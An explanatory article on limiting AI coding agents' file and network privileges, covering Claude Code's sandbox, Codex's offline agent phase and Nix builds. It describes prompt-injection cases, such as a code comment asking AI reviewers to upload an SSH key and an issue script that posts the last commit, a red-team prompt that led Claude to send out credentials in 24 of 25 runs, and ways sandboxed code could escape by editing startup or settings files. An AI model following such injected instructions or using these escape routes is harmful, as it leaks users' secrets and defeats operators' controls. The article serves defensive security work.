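# Network egress control for AI agents: separating filesystem privileges from outbound connectivity

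## Reading files and sending data out are separate privileges

Network egress control limits which connections a program may open to systems outside the environment it runs in. Egress is the traffic that leaves, and an egress policy is the set of rules for what may leave. Companies have long applied such rules to servers and office computers. AI agents make them more pressing, because an agent runs commands that nobody wrote in advance, often on a machine that also holds passwords, keys and unpublished code.

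A coding agent is a language model connected to a developer's tools. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Narasimha (2026) describes how an agent that has been given a goal picks a tool and its arguments, gets the result back as text, and repeats these steps until it judges the goal met. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sorts what the tools do into three effects: reading files, writing files and running shell commands. Shell commands are by far the broadest, because an unrestricted command can itself read secrets, install packages and reach the network with the privileges of the user who started the agent.

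When a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test in a web service, the agent might read the test and the code it exercises, run the test suite, download a newer version of an outdated library from a package registry (a public service, such as npm or PyPI, from which build tools fetch software libraries), edit two files and run the tests again. A few directories away is a cloud credential file, which holds the keys that let programs act on the company's cloud account. Any command the agent runs can open that file as easily as the developer can. Gyorffy explains in *Your coding agent has your keys* that the operating system treats a local agent as one more process owned by the user's account, so ordinary file permissions do not distinguish the agent from the developer.

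### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Exfiltration means sending data out of an environment to someone who should not have it. With agents, the usual worry is that it starts with prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that agents are vulnerable because a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish which instructions have authority.

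A stranger's text can reach an agent through many parts of a software project. *Authority Is Not a String* lists the project's README, instruction files that load automatically, prompt templates stored with the code, comments in source files, and command output. The developer in the example need not be careless for this to happen, since asking the agent to look at a contributed change is enough.

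Developers train models to refuse injected instructions, and the refusals have become much more reliable, but they are still a poor safeguard for a cloud credential. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's view that some of these attacks on AI browsers are likely here to stay. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check would replace approval of each action in most new sessions of the company's coding agent. Willison (2026) reviewed the evidence for the change, including tests by Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic had commissioned, in which none of 720 attempts across 72 injection scenarios succeeded against three Claude models running with the check. The result covers only those scenarios, and Willison wanted independent confirmation. He also doubted that any check could recognize a harmful package behind an ordinary-looking instruction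 to install it. Later that month, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack on the same check that, by Rehberger's figures, works 80% of the time.

Human approval does worse than the automated check. Willison reports that Anthropic's evidence included a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom encountered one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check would have blocked 89% of the commands.

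Narasimha concludes that the model is not a security boundary, and that every control should hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent. OpenAI, a vendor, similarly argues in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that because some manipulation will succeed, the system around the model should limit the harm it can do. OpenAI looks for a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). For a stolen key, the sink is the outbound connection.

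### Two limits, four combinations

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what programs can reach. Filesystem isolation limits the files and directories a program can read or change, and network isolation limits the outside hosts it can connect to. An operator can set either without the other because the operating system enforces them separately. For example, the sandbox in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) uses one Linux mechanism to remove network access and another to restrict file access. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode has no sandbox, and so neither kind of isolation, and that Claude Code's sandbox is optional.

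The table below shows each combination of the two limits. "Secret files" means files the task does not need, such as the cloud credential file. The agent has to read the project files in every combination.

| | Network closed | Network open |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret files unreadable** | The agent can delete or spoil any file it may write. | Downloads can bring in malicious code, and the project's own source can leak. |
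| **Secret files readable** | Secrets can end up in logs or project files, but cannot leave over the network. File damage remains possible. | A program can read a secret and send it to a stranger. Every other harm in the table is possible too. |

Only the bottom right cell has everything needed to steal a credential. UT Austin's lecture *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* gives an example. A developer asks an AI agent to review a contributed change, and a comment in the change asks AI reviewers to include the developer's private SSH key (a file that proves the developer's identity to other machines) in a supposed diagnostic upload. Restoring the project from a saved checkpoint doesn't help, because it can't recall a key that has been sent. A permission prompt helps if the developer reads it. Either sandbox stops the theft, the filesystem sandbox by refusing to open the key and the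 network sandbox by refusing the upload.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of private data, external communication and untrusted content. Removing untrusted content would in principle also prevent the theft, but a coding agent can seldom avoid it, since tasks such as reviewing a stranger's code require reading it. The table therefore assumes untrusted content is present.

### Counting secrets and destinations

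Suppose programs in the sandbox can read *s* secrets and reach *d* destinations where they can leave data that an outsider can collect. Each secret can go to each destination, so there are *s* × *d* ways to lose a secret.

Suppose the developer's machine holds the cloud credential file and an SSH key, so *s* is 2. With an open network, *d* has no useful upper limit, because an attacker can always set up another server. If the operator permits only the package registry, a code host (a service such as GitHub that stores source code repositories) and a documentation site, *d* is 2. The registry accepts new packages from account holders, and the code host accepts uploads of code. The documentation site does not count because it only serves pages, and outsiders cannot read any records it keeps of the requests it receives.

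| Arrangement | Readable secrets | Destinations that accept data | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 2 | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |
| Three permitted hosts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Three permitted hosts, SSH key hidden | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three permitted hosts, both files hidden | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both files readable, network closed | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either privilege completely reduces the count of pairs to zero. Restricting both only lowers it, and a single remaining pair is enough to leak the credential. The count does not measure probability, and a key to a test account counts the same as a key to the production system. Willison's advice to give agents only non-production credentials with strict spending limits does not change the count, but it reduces the damage possible through each pair.

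It is also easy to get *s* wrong. Developers often load credentials into environment variables, which are settings a program inherits when it starts. Hiding the credentials file does not hide the copy in the environment. *The network is the open side of the sandbox*, an engineering post by the developer tools company Tuist, gives reading and sending such a variable as its first example of what file isolation misses.

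Which limit to choose depends on what the job requires. If the source code is confidential, *s* cannot fall to zero, because the agent has to read the code to repair it. The protection then has to come from restricting the network. If the build has to fetch libraries from a registry that also accepts uploads, *d* stays above zero as long as the operator controls access by host alone, so the operator has to remove the secrets from the agent's reach instead. Much commercial software is confidential and has outside dependencies, so it has both problems.

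### What each limit leaves open

Closing the network does not protect the files on the machine. Willison treats accidental damage, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, as a safety problem separate from prompt injection. Version control can undo much of this damage, but uncommitted work may be lost permanently. A closed network may also only delay a leak. If a secret ends up in a log or test file inside the project, it leaks when the developer publishes the project. Harmful code in the project can also leak data later, when someone runs it on a connected machine. UT Austin's lecture therefore recommends reviewing an agent's output before it crosses a trust boundary.

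An agent that can't read secrets but has open network access can still download and run harmful code. Tuist describes one agent that installs a tampered package, whose installation script runs before anyone has reviewed it, and another that fetches a remote script and runs it immediately. Even if the downloaded code finds no credentials to steal, it can alter the project, and responses from outside can give the agent further instructions.

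Each limit also helps enforce the other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which describes sandboxing in Claude Code, argues that a sandbox needs both. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys, and without filesystem isolation, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. A program that can rewrite system files may be able to change what runs outside the sandbox, where the network rules do not apply. So although the privileges are separate, a network limit depends on protecting the files that enforce it.

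Opinions differ on which privilege is easier to give up. Willison considers outbound communication by far the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful. He was commenting on OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting that gives up some features to limit outbound requests, and his view fits chat assistants better than software work. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, another lecture in the Texas course, warns that package installation fails with the network off. Narasimha would give sandboxes no outside access by default and send exceptions through an inspecting proxy with human approval, but an agent that installs packages all day would need those exceptions routinely.

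### The confinement problem and least privilege

This problem predates language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to a program that somebody else owns. Protection systems of the time could already keep such a program from accessing data the customer had not granted it. Lampson's concern was that the program might pass the data it had been granted to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, such a leak generally leaves no evidence in the program's output.

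Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. Lampson thought the rule sufficient but "quite impractical", much as it would be for a build that needs packages. The note sorts the remaining leaks into three kinds: storage that someone else can read later, legitimate channels that the program needs for its work, and covert channels that nobody designed to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed. Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill, which the program's owner must receive and in which the program could encode a little of the customer's data. A strict format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. A permitted domain can leak data in the same way, but it can carry far more than a bill.

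Two years later, in 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined confinement as allowing a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them. This definition already separates access to data from the ability to release them. The paper also states the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or an error, so it applies even to programs that nobody suspects of bad intent. Repairing the test in the web service requires the project's files and a package registry, but not the cloud credential file or the rest of the internet.

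Three more of the paper's principles apply directly to egress. Fail-safe defaults, which network engineers now call default deny, means that the policy refuses any access that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer this because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block something legitimate, and someone soon complains, while people may not notice a mistake in a rule that forbids access, which tends to let something through. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, so a network must have no route around the checkpoint. Separation of privilege, in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, means a lock that needs two keys, so that no single accident or deception opens it. This is the best argument for setting both limits even though either one brings the count to zero, because one badly written rule then does not by itself release the credential.

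### One HTTPS request in four steps

The usual checkpoint is an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that receives all outbound traffic and applies the egress policy to it. The policy is most often an allow list of permitted destinations, usually domain names, with everything else refused. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a fixed list of 205 domains. A firewall rule rejects any traffic from the agent's account that bypasses the proxy, and a request for an unlisted domain returns an error. Before each agent starts, probes confirm that forbidden connections fail and permitted ones still work. The sandbox in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) has the same basic design, with a default-deny proxy as the only way out and only port 443, the standard HTTPS port, permitted.

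How finely a proxy can judge depends on what it can see. When the agent in the example downloads its library without a proxy, the HTTPS request goes through four steps:

1. **Name lookup.** The build tool asks DNS, the system that translates a domain name into a network address, for the registry's address. A filter at this step sees the domain name.
2. **Connection.** The tool opens a connection to that address. A filter sees the numerical address and the port.
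3. **Encryption.** The tool and the server set up TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS. The tool usually announces the domain name unencrypted, so that the server can present the matching certificate, and a filter can read that name.
4. **Request.** Inside the encryption, the tool sends an HTTP method (the verb of the request, such as GET to fetch or POST to submit), a path, some headers and perhaps a body. A filter that only relays the traffic sees how much data passes and when.

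With an egress proxy, the tool normally sends the domain name to the proxy, which looks up the address. Narasimha explains that names make better rules than addresses because the addresses of outside services change. But a program can announce a name that doesn't match the address it connects to, so a careful policy has to include a check that they match.

The operator needs TLS inspection to see the fourth step. In TLS inspection, a trusted proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic so that rules can apply to individual requests. Tuist's system creates a certificate authority for each session and makes the programs in the sandbox trust it, which lets the proxy read the method, host, path and headers of every request. Tuist had to put the certificates where different programming tools look for them, and Java programs still need separate preparation. The proxy also handles everything in readable form, including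 passwords, so it must be protected too.

Without inspection, downloading a library and publishing a package to the same registry look much alike, because both are encrypted connections to a permitted domain. An operator who allows a code host so that an agent can download from it therefore also permits every upload the host will accept. Forbidding uploads would not be enough, because, as Willison points out, any HTTP request can carry stolen data in its URL. OpenAI has built separate protections against leaks through links for this reason. Whether an outsider can then collect the data depends on what the host does with the request, which a list of domain names doesn't show.

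## How Claude Code limits files and network separately

Claude Code's sandbox has one layer for files and another for the network, and an operator can turn off the file layer while keeping the network layer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox is off by default, and a developer turns it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux environment inside Windows). Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed on Windows itself and, by default, on any machine that lacks a component the sandbox needs. A company that depends on the sandbox should turn on `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit at startup instead.

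### How a sandboxed command runs

Suppose the agent repairing the test in the web service runs `npm install` to fetch the newer library. With the sandbox on, Claude Code starts the command under restrictions the operating system enforces. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework. On Linux and WSL2 it uses bubblewrap, a sandboxing tool that needs no administrator rights. Claude Code also has permission rules, but those match the text of a command before it runs, and the text `npm install` doesn't show what a package's installation script will do. The operating system's restrictions apply to the running process, regardless of the command's text.

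npm then starts other programs, including any installation scripts that come with the packages. Each of them inherits the restrictions of the process that started it. A limit on npm alone would be nearly useless, because the developer at least knows what npm is and has probably never seen the scripts.

When one of these programs tries to write a file, the operating system checks the path and allows the write only in the project directory, a temporary directory or a directory the developer has added.

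The network layer removes a command's direct access to the network. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no connection to the machine's real network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the sandbox's proxy. When Anthropic launched the feature in October 2025, it described the remaining path as a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, which leads to a proxy outside the sandbox.

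Claude Code sets environment variables that direct programs to this proxy. npm, curl, and git (over HTTPS) read them. A program that ignores them gets no connection, which is why most database drivers fail inside the sandbox even when the operator has permitted their host. This is a nuisance for developers, but Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires it. The sandbox enforces the limit by leaving no network route except the proxy, and the variables only help programs find it.

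The proxy checks the hostname npm requests against its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the hostname passes, the proxy looks up its IP addresses. It refuses the connection if all of them are local, such as the address from which cloud servers fetch their configuration. Otherwise, it relays the traffic, by default without TLS inspection.

### What the defaults permit

The defaults are much stricter for the network than for reading files. The list of allowed domains starts empty, but sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, which Anthropic points out includes credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so a newly enabled sandbox leaves the cloud credential file and the SSH key readable while the network is closed. In the count of secrets and destinations, *s* is still 2 and *d* is 0, so the protection depends on keeping *d* low.

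It rarely stays at 0, because the first `npm install` needs the registry. Who decides whether to open a new host depends on the permission mode:

- **Manual approval.** The developer gets a prompt. "Yes" opens the host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" opens it for future sessions too.
- **Auto mode.** Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier (the automated check that replaces approval prompts) reviews the list together with the command. An approved host is open to that command alone, for as long as it runs.
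- **Bypass mode.** Claude Code skips permission prompts and lets connections to unlisted hosts through.

Auto mode gives the narrowest of these grants because the registry is open during the installation and closed again when the tests run. None of the three is strictly default deny. For that, an operator has to turn on `strictAllowlist`, which blocks every unlisted host in every mode, or `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, its equivalent for organizations.

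A developer can also open a host by writing a rule that lets WebFetch, Claude Code's tool for retrieving web pages, fetch from a given domain. The same rule opens the domain to sandboxed commands, which is easy to overlook. A developer who only wants the agent to read a site's documentation therefore also permits any program in the sandbox to send data to that site.

Operators can lower *s* as well. The `sandbox.credentials` setting blocks reads of the files it lists and removes the listed environment variables before each command, so it also covers copies of a key that file isolation alone would miss. A list entry can also mask a credential instead of removing it. Programs in the sandbox then see a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to hosts the operator has chosen. This lets npm log in to a private registry without any program in the sandbox holding the real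 token. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt TLS, a feature Anthropic still labels experimental, and on macOS a masked file is unreadable. Masking prevents theft of the token, but a malicious script could still misuse it by sending requests to the registry and having the proxy attach the token.

### Turning off only the filesystem layer

Claude Code's `sandbox.filesystem.disabled` setting removes the limits on files but keeps those on the network, which is the clearest evidence that the two layers are separate. Anthropic added it in version 2.1.216 on July 20, 2026. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates*, tested it the next day with the npm registry and GitHub as the permitted domains. Connections to those domains went through without a prompt, while an unlisted domain still triggered a request for approval. The setting also allowed a write outside the project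 directory that the sandbox otherwise rejected. An operator can nearly achieve the reverse, limiting files while leaving the network open, with a wildcard rule that permits every domain.

Ishikawa recommends the setting for containers and for continuous integration (systems that automatically build and test each change), where something else already isolates the files. Claude Code now accepts the setting only from the user's settings, the organization's managed settings or a command-line flag, so the article's advice to put it in a project's settings file is out of date. Project settings can be included in a repository, so if Claude Code accepted the setting there, a stranger's code could switch off a protection on the machine of anyone who opened it.

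Turning off the file layer also turns off part of the credential protection. Claude Code still removes the listed environment variables, but commands can read the files on the deny list again.

### Whether a sandbox needs both

Anthropic's argument that a sandbox needs both kinds of isolation has two halves, and they need testing separately.

With Claude Code's default read access, an open network lets a compromised agent send out secrets. Even if the operator hid every credential, the project's source code would remain exposed.

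Without filesystem isolation, the agent could also gain network access. The proxy would still be in place, but it only governs programs inside the sandbox. Some programs outside the sandbox take instructions from files. For example, a new terminal window runs the shell's startup file, and Claude Code's own settings can name commands to run automatically. If a sandboxed command can write anywhere, it can change one of these files, and a program outside the sandbox can later follow the altered instructions with the developer's full access and no proxy. Anthropic warns that even locking the list of domains doesn't remove this risk, since the lock applies only inside the sandbox.

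Claude Code's file layer blocks some writes even inside the project directory. The protected files include Claude Code's settings, git hooks (scripts that git runs automatically), shell startup files and editor configuration. They stay protected even if an operator's rule allows writes to the surrounding directory.

Both the file and network layers have had security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a gap in the protection of one settings file that could let sandboxed code arrange to run outside the sandbox later. Version 2.1.2 fixed it. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that the software underneath the sandbox did not properly enforce network isolation when the policy listed no permitted domains, a flaw that has since been patched. It affected operators who wanted no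 network access at all, and with default read access, the file layer would not have stopped their credentials from being sent out.

So the claim holds on a developer's own machine, but it is broader than it needs to be. The network limit depends on restricting writes to files that other programs will later run. It doesn't depend on restricting reads, which protects secrets rather than the sandbox itself, and Claude Code's defaults leave nearly everything readable.

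The claim is harder to apply to a container that the operator discards after one job. The container already protects the host's files, but a later step of the job that runs outside Claude Code's sandbox can run files that the agent changed, with whatever network access the container has. Turning off Claude Code's file layer in such a container is safe only if nothing else runs afterwards or if the container limits the network too. Anthropic recommends turning it off only for workloads that the operator trusts not to widen their own access, so the setting is a poor fit for an agent that reads strangers' code.

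### What the approval figures measure

Anthropic built the sandbox partly because developers were tired of approving commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

These approval rates are weak evidence of inattention, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and an attentive developer would approve most of them too. Measuring inattention requires knowing how many of the approved commands should have been refused. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do object when they read what they are asked to approve, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a request to run the tests.

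The study of paid testers is better evidence, because every tester faced a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but it could also be that the testers who click quickly were the ones who got through 50 prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so developers might block more of these commands on their own machines.

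Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. For these users, the realistic alternative to a sandbox is often no review at all.

Anthropic reported at launch that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The reduction also depends on the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, because the sandbox's other mode keeps the usual prompts.

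The permission prompts that remain with sandboxing matter more than those it removes. Some are requests to allow connections to a new host. Others appear when a command has failed in the sandbox and Claude proposes to rerun it outside. Approving one of these removes both the file and network limits from that command. If an existing rule permits the command, it also permits the retry, so no prompt appears. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries.

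Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuration and anything that requires wider access breaks the isolation. Anthropic presents auto mode as a compromise for people who won't do that work.

### When the harmful request comes from the user

Auto mode and the model's training both rely heavily on what the user seems to want. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which this failed to protect an employee's credentials. A researcher emailed the employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, presenting it as ordinary collaboration. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credential file and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude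 sent out the credentials 24 times.

The 96% figure is the success rate of one prompt that had already worked, repeated 25 times, not the rate at which Claude leaks credentials in general. It is consistent with the tests in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Those tests hid the attacker's instructions in content the agent read, so a check could compare them with the user's request. Here the attacker's instructions were the user's request. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

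Anthropic concludes that the only reliable defense in such a case is the environment, with an egress control that blocks the upload regardless of anyone's intent and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach. The 24 runs are strong evidence against relying on the model, but the argument for relying on the environment rests on how its controls work, which depends heavily on how they are configured.

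The sandbox's defaults let shell commands read the credential file. The proxy would hold the upload because the attacker's host is not on the allowlist. With manual approval, the employee would then get a prompt and might well approve it, having already believed the email. With `strictAllowlist` on, the proxy would block the upload without a prompt. Listing the credential file under `sandbox.credentials` would stop shell commands from reading it.

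Anthropic has since strengthened the automated check as well. By August 2026, sending secrets to an outside party was one of the actions the classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This addresses the February case directly, but a classifier can still miss some attempts. In the March evaluation, an earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

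### Tools outside the sandbox

The sandbox confines shell commands but not Claude Code's other ways of accessing files and the network. These include its built-in tools; hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session; local MCP servers, which are programs on the developer's machine that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol; and mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code.

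| What runs | Inside the shell sandbox? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Yes, by default | Permission rules |
| Built-in tools for reading and editing files | No | Permission rules |
| WebFetch and web search | No | Permission rules |
| Hooks, local MCP servers and helper commands | No | Only the limits on the developer's own account |
| Mods | No | For calls to Claude Code's tools, deny rules and organization policy |
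| Shell commands the operator has exempted | No | Permission rules |

An allow list for commands therefore doesn't restrict everything the agent does. Anthropic states that blocking a file for sandboxed commands does not stop the built-in Read tool from opening it, and that the list of allowed domains does not limit WebFetch. In the February case, an operator who had hidden the credential file from the shell would still have needed a permission rule to stop the Read tool from opening it.

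The same gap can make the operator undercount destinations. Suppose the operator has permitted the package registry, a code host and a documentation site. Only the first two accept data that an outsider could collect, so the operator believes *d* is 2. If the developer has also installed a local MCP server that files reports in an outside bug tracker, the agent has another place to send data. The server's connections bypass the sandbox's proxy, so inspecting the proxy's list would not reveal this destination.

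Operators create a similar gap deliberately when they exempt a command from the sandbox. They often exempt Docker, a tool for running containers, because it doesn't work inside the sandbox. An exempted command runs with no file limits and no proxy. If it takes its instructions from a file in the project, as `docker compose` does, Claude can edit that file before the command runs. Anthropic recommends narrow exemptions for this reason. If a tool only needs one more directory or host, adding that to the sandbox's rules is safer than exempting the tool.

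Recent releases have both tightened and loosened these limits. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that makes the built-in editing tools refuse paths outside the working directories in every permission mode. Since November 9, mods that Claude writes itself turn on without user approval in auto and bypass modes, even where an organization has locked the list of domains or forbidden commands from running outside the sandbox. Administrators can therefore no longer assume that these restrictions keep agent-written code behind the proxy.

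### Enclosing the whole process

Running Claude Code itself inside an isolated environment confines its file tools, web tools, hooks and local servers as well as its shell commands. Anthropic's guide to isolated environments says the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended work and describes several alternatives.

The lightest option is the sandbox runtime, the open-source package on which Anthropic built the shell sandbox. It applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to the entire Claude Code process. By default it blocks the network and nearly all writes, so the operator has to permit what Claude Code needs to run: the project directory, a temporary directory, Claude Code's own configuration files and the model provider's address. If the runtime's settings file is missing, it starts with these defaults, and if the file is invalid, it does not start. Both behaviors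 are fail-safe defaults in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. The package is still a research preview.

A container gives Claude Code its own file system with only the project attached, and Anthropic publishes an example container whose firewall blocks every destination not on a list. A virtual machine separates the agent further by giving it its own operating system kernel. Claude Code itself can enforce only the built-in shell sandbox, so an organization that wants every developer to use a container has to prevent them from running Claude Code elsewhere, for example with device management software.

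The network limit still depends on the file limit when Claude Code runs inside an enclosure. Claude Code has to write to its configuration directory, so an enclosed session could leave settings there that take effect the next time someone starts Claude Code without the enclosure. Anthropic advises denying writes to the specific files that hold these settings and reviewing the writable directories after an unattended run. The review matters more on Linux, where the runtime's list of protected files is set at startup and does not cover a repository that the agent downloads later.

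Enclosure also can't block every host, since Claude Code has to contact its model provider. Even that access can be enough for a leak, as when files left Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, through Anthropic's own approved domain. A single boundary also has a single list of allowed hosts, which must include every host that any enclosed tool needs. If the MCP server needs the bug tracker, the outer boundary has to let everything inside reach it, including the installation scripts that npm runs. Running the shell sandbox inside the container solves this problem, because the outer list can then cover the whole agent while a shorter list applies to its commands.

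## How OpenAI Codex cuts off the internet after setup

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a cloud version that runs each task in a container on OpenAI's servers and a local version that runs on the developer's machine. In the cloud version, the developer's setup script runs first, with full internet access, and installs what the project needs. The agent then starts with internet access off by default. On June 3, 2025, OpenAI launched an option to turn on the agent's internet access (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "complex tradeoffs" when he announced the option.

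### One task in two phases

Suppose the developer gives the failing test in the web service to Codex in the cloud. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes what happens next. OpenAI creates a container with the project's code and runs the setup script, which for this project might contain only `npm install`. OpenAI then applies the environment's internet setting, and the agent starts editing code and running tests. When the agent finishes, it presents its answer and the lines it changed.

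To save time on later tasks, OpenAI keeps the container's state after setup for up to 12 hours. When a task resumes a saved container, Codex switches to the branch the task needs and runs an optional maintenance script, which can update dependencies.

OpenAI also removes secrets before the agent starts. If the project uses private packages, the developer can store a registry token as a secret, and the setup script can log in with it.

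| Phase | Who chooses the commands | Stored secrets | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | The developer, in advance | Readable | Open |
| Agent | The model, as it works | None | Closed by default |

Separating setup from the agent's work protects against prompt injection because no model chooses commands while the network is open. When a model later chooses commands, possibly after reading untrusted text, it has no access to the secrets or the internet. Many projects need the internet only to install dependencies, so their agents can do the whole job without network access.

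Developers can accidentally leave credentials where the agent can read them. Ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so a key entered as a variable instead of a secret stays readable. A setup script can also write a token to a file that the agent later reads. OpenAI suggests saving variables that should outlast setup in the shell's startup file, but that file is the wrong place for a token because the agent can read it.

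A tampered package is a bigger problem because its installation script runs during setup, when the secrets are readable and the network is open. The script can steal a credential before the agent starts, and closing the network afterwards can't undo that. A registry token that permits only downloads would limit the damage.

### Needs that come up after setup

In the web service, the agent discovers that a library is outdated only after reading the failing test, when it can no longer download the newer version. The developer can add that version to the setup script and run the task again, or turn on internet access for the agent. Turning on access is more convenient, but the setting applies to the whole environment, so enabling it to get one library can also give every later task internet access.

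Users on OpenAI's forum describe both solutions. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a user who wanted Codex to run and fix tests was advised to put the install command in the setup script. In *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting*, a developer usually lets Codex choose the Python packages for a feature. The developer needed access to a package registry, but allowed every domain because nobody could list the packages beforehand. Codex still reported blocked downloads. A few forum posts can't show how common such broad access is.

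Tests that call an outside service are harder to prepare for, because a setup script can't install somebody else's service. The developer can replace it with a local imitation, which may behave differently, or give the agent internet access, though requests may still fail. In *Codex internet access not working*, a developer's tests could not reach the Alpaca API, and another user's requests failed with internet access on. One reply said that Node programs have to use the environment's proxy setting. All outbound traffic from a cloud environment goes through an HTTP proxy, so programs that ignore the proxy fail, as they do in Claude Code's sandbox.

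The agent also cannot read live documentation. The setup script can download a manual, but only if the developer knows which one the agent will need.

OpenAI also sells hosted sandboxes to developers who build their own agents. Like Codex, these run setup commands before the agent starts, but they leave outbound access on by default. A developer can turn it off or restrict it to between 1 and 100 exact hostnames. An operator who moves from Codex to these sandboxes therefore has to set the network policy explicitly.

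### How Nix ties each download to a hash

Nix, a package manager and build tool, cuts off outside network access for each build step rather than for a phase. According to Nix's *Building*, the program that runs an ordinary derivation, Nix's term for the recipe for a step, gets only a loopback network, which connects the build environment to itself.

Downloads use an exception called a fixed-output derivation. Nix's *Advanced Attributes* explains that its recipe declares in advance a cryptographic hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The step can use the network, but Nix then hashes the output and fails the build if the two hashes differ. A project can therefore switch download servers without changing the hash, because Nix checks the file itself.

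For the web service, each library would be a separate download with its own hash, and the tests would run without a network. If the registry supplied an altered copy of a library, the build would fail. Codex doesn't require this check during setup, but a setup script can do a similar one using a lockfile, where npm records package hashes.

The hash restricts only what the download program brings in. Nix checks it after the program has finished, by which time the program could have sent data anywhere. Nix protects against leaks mainly by limiting which files the program can read. The program has access to its declared inputs and a few system files, and Nix clears its environment variables except those the recipe specifies. A Nix download step therefore has little to leak over the network, whereas Codex's setup phase has access to both the network and secrets.

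Nix's main stated purpose for this design is determinism, meaning that the same recipe keeps producing the same result. It was never meant to contain an agent. An agent that can write and run its own fixed-output derivations has network access again, so the operator would still need an egress policy. Nix also doesn't solve the problem of an agent finding halfway through a task that it needs another library, but it shows that the permission could cover one file with a known hash instead of a whole domain for the rest of the task.

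### An issue that asks for the last commit

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes an example of what can go wrong when a developer turns access on. The developer asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue and gives its address. The issue looks like a bug report about a script error, with a request to run the script and provide the output. The script sends the project's most recent commit to an outside server in a POST request.

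OpenAI says the attack leaks the commit message, but the command also outputs the code that the commit changed. Removing secrets before the agent phase doesn't protect this data, because it is part of the project the agent has to read, so the network settings have to stop the upload.

| Agent's internet setting | Can it open the issue? | Does the POST upload succeed? | Could a GET address carry the same data to that server? |
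|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | No | No |
| On, preset domain list, all methods | Yes | No, the server is not listed | No, the server is not listed |
| On, all domains, only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS | Yes | No, the method is forbidden | Yes |
| On, all domains, all methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Internet access is off by default, which is the strongest protection. This setting also prevents the agent from opening the issue, so the developer would have to paste the text into the task. The hidden request would still reach the agent, but the upload would fail.

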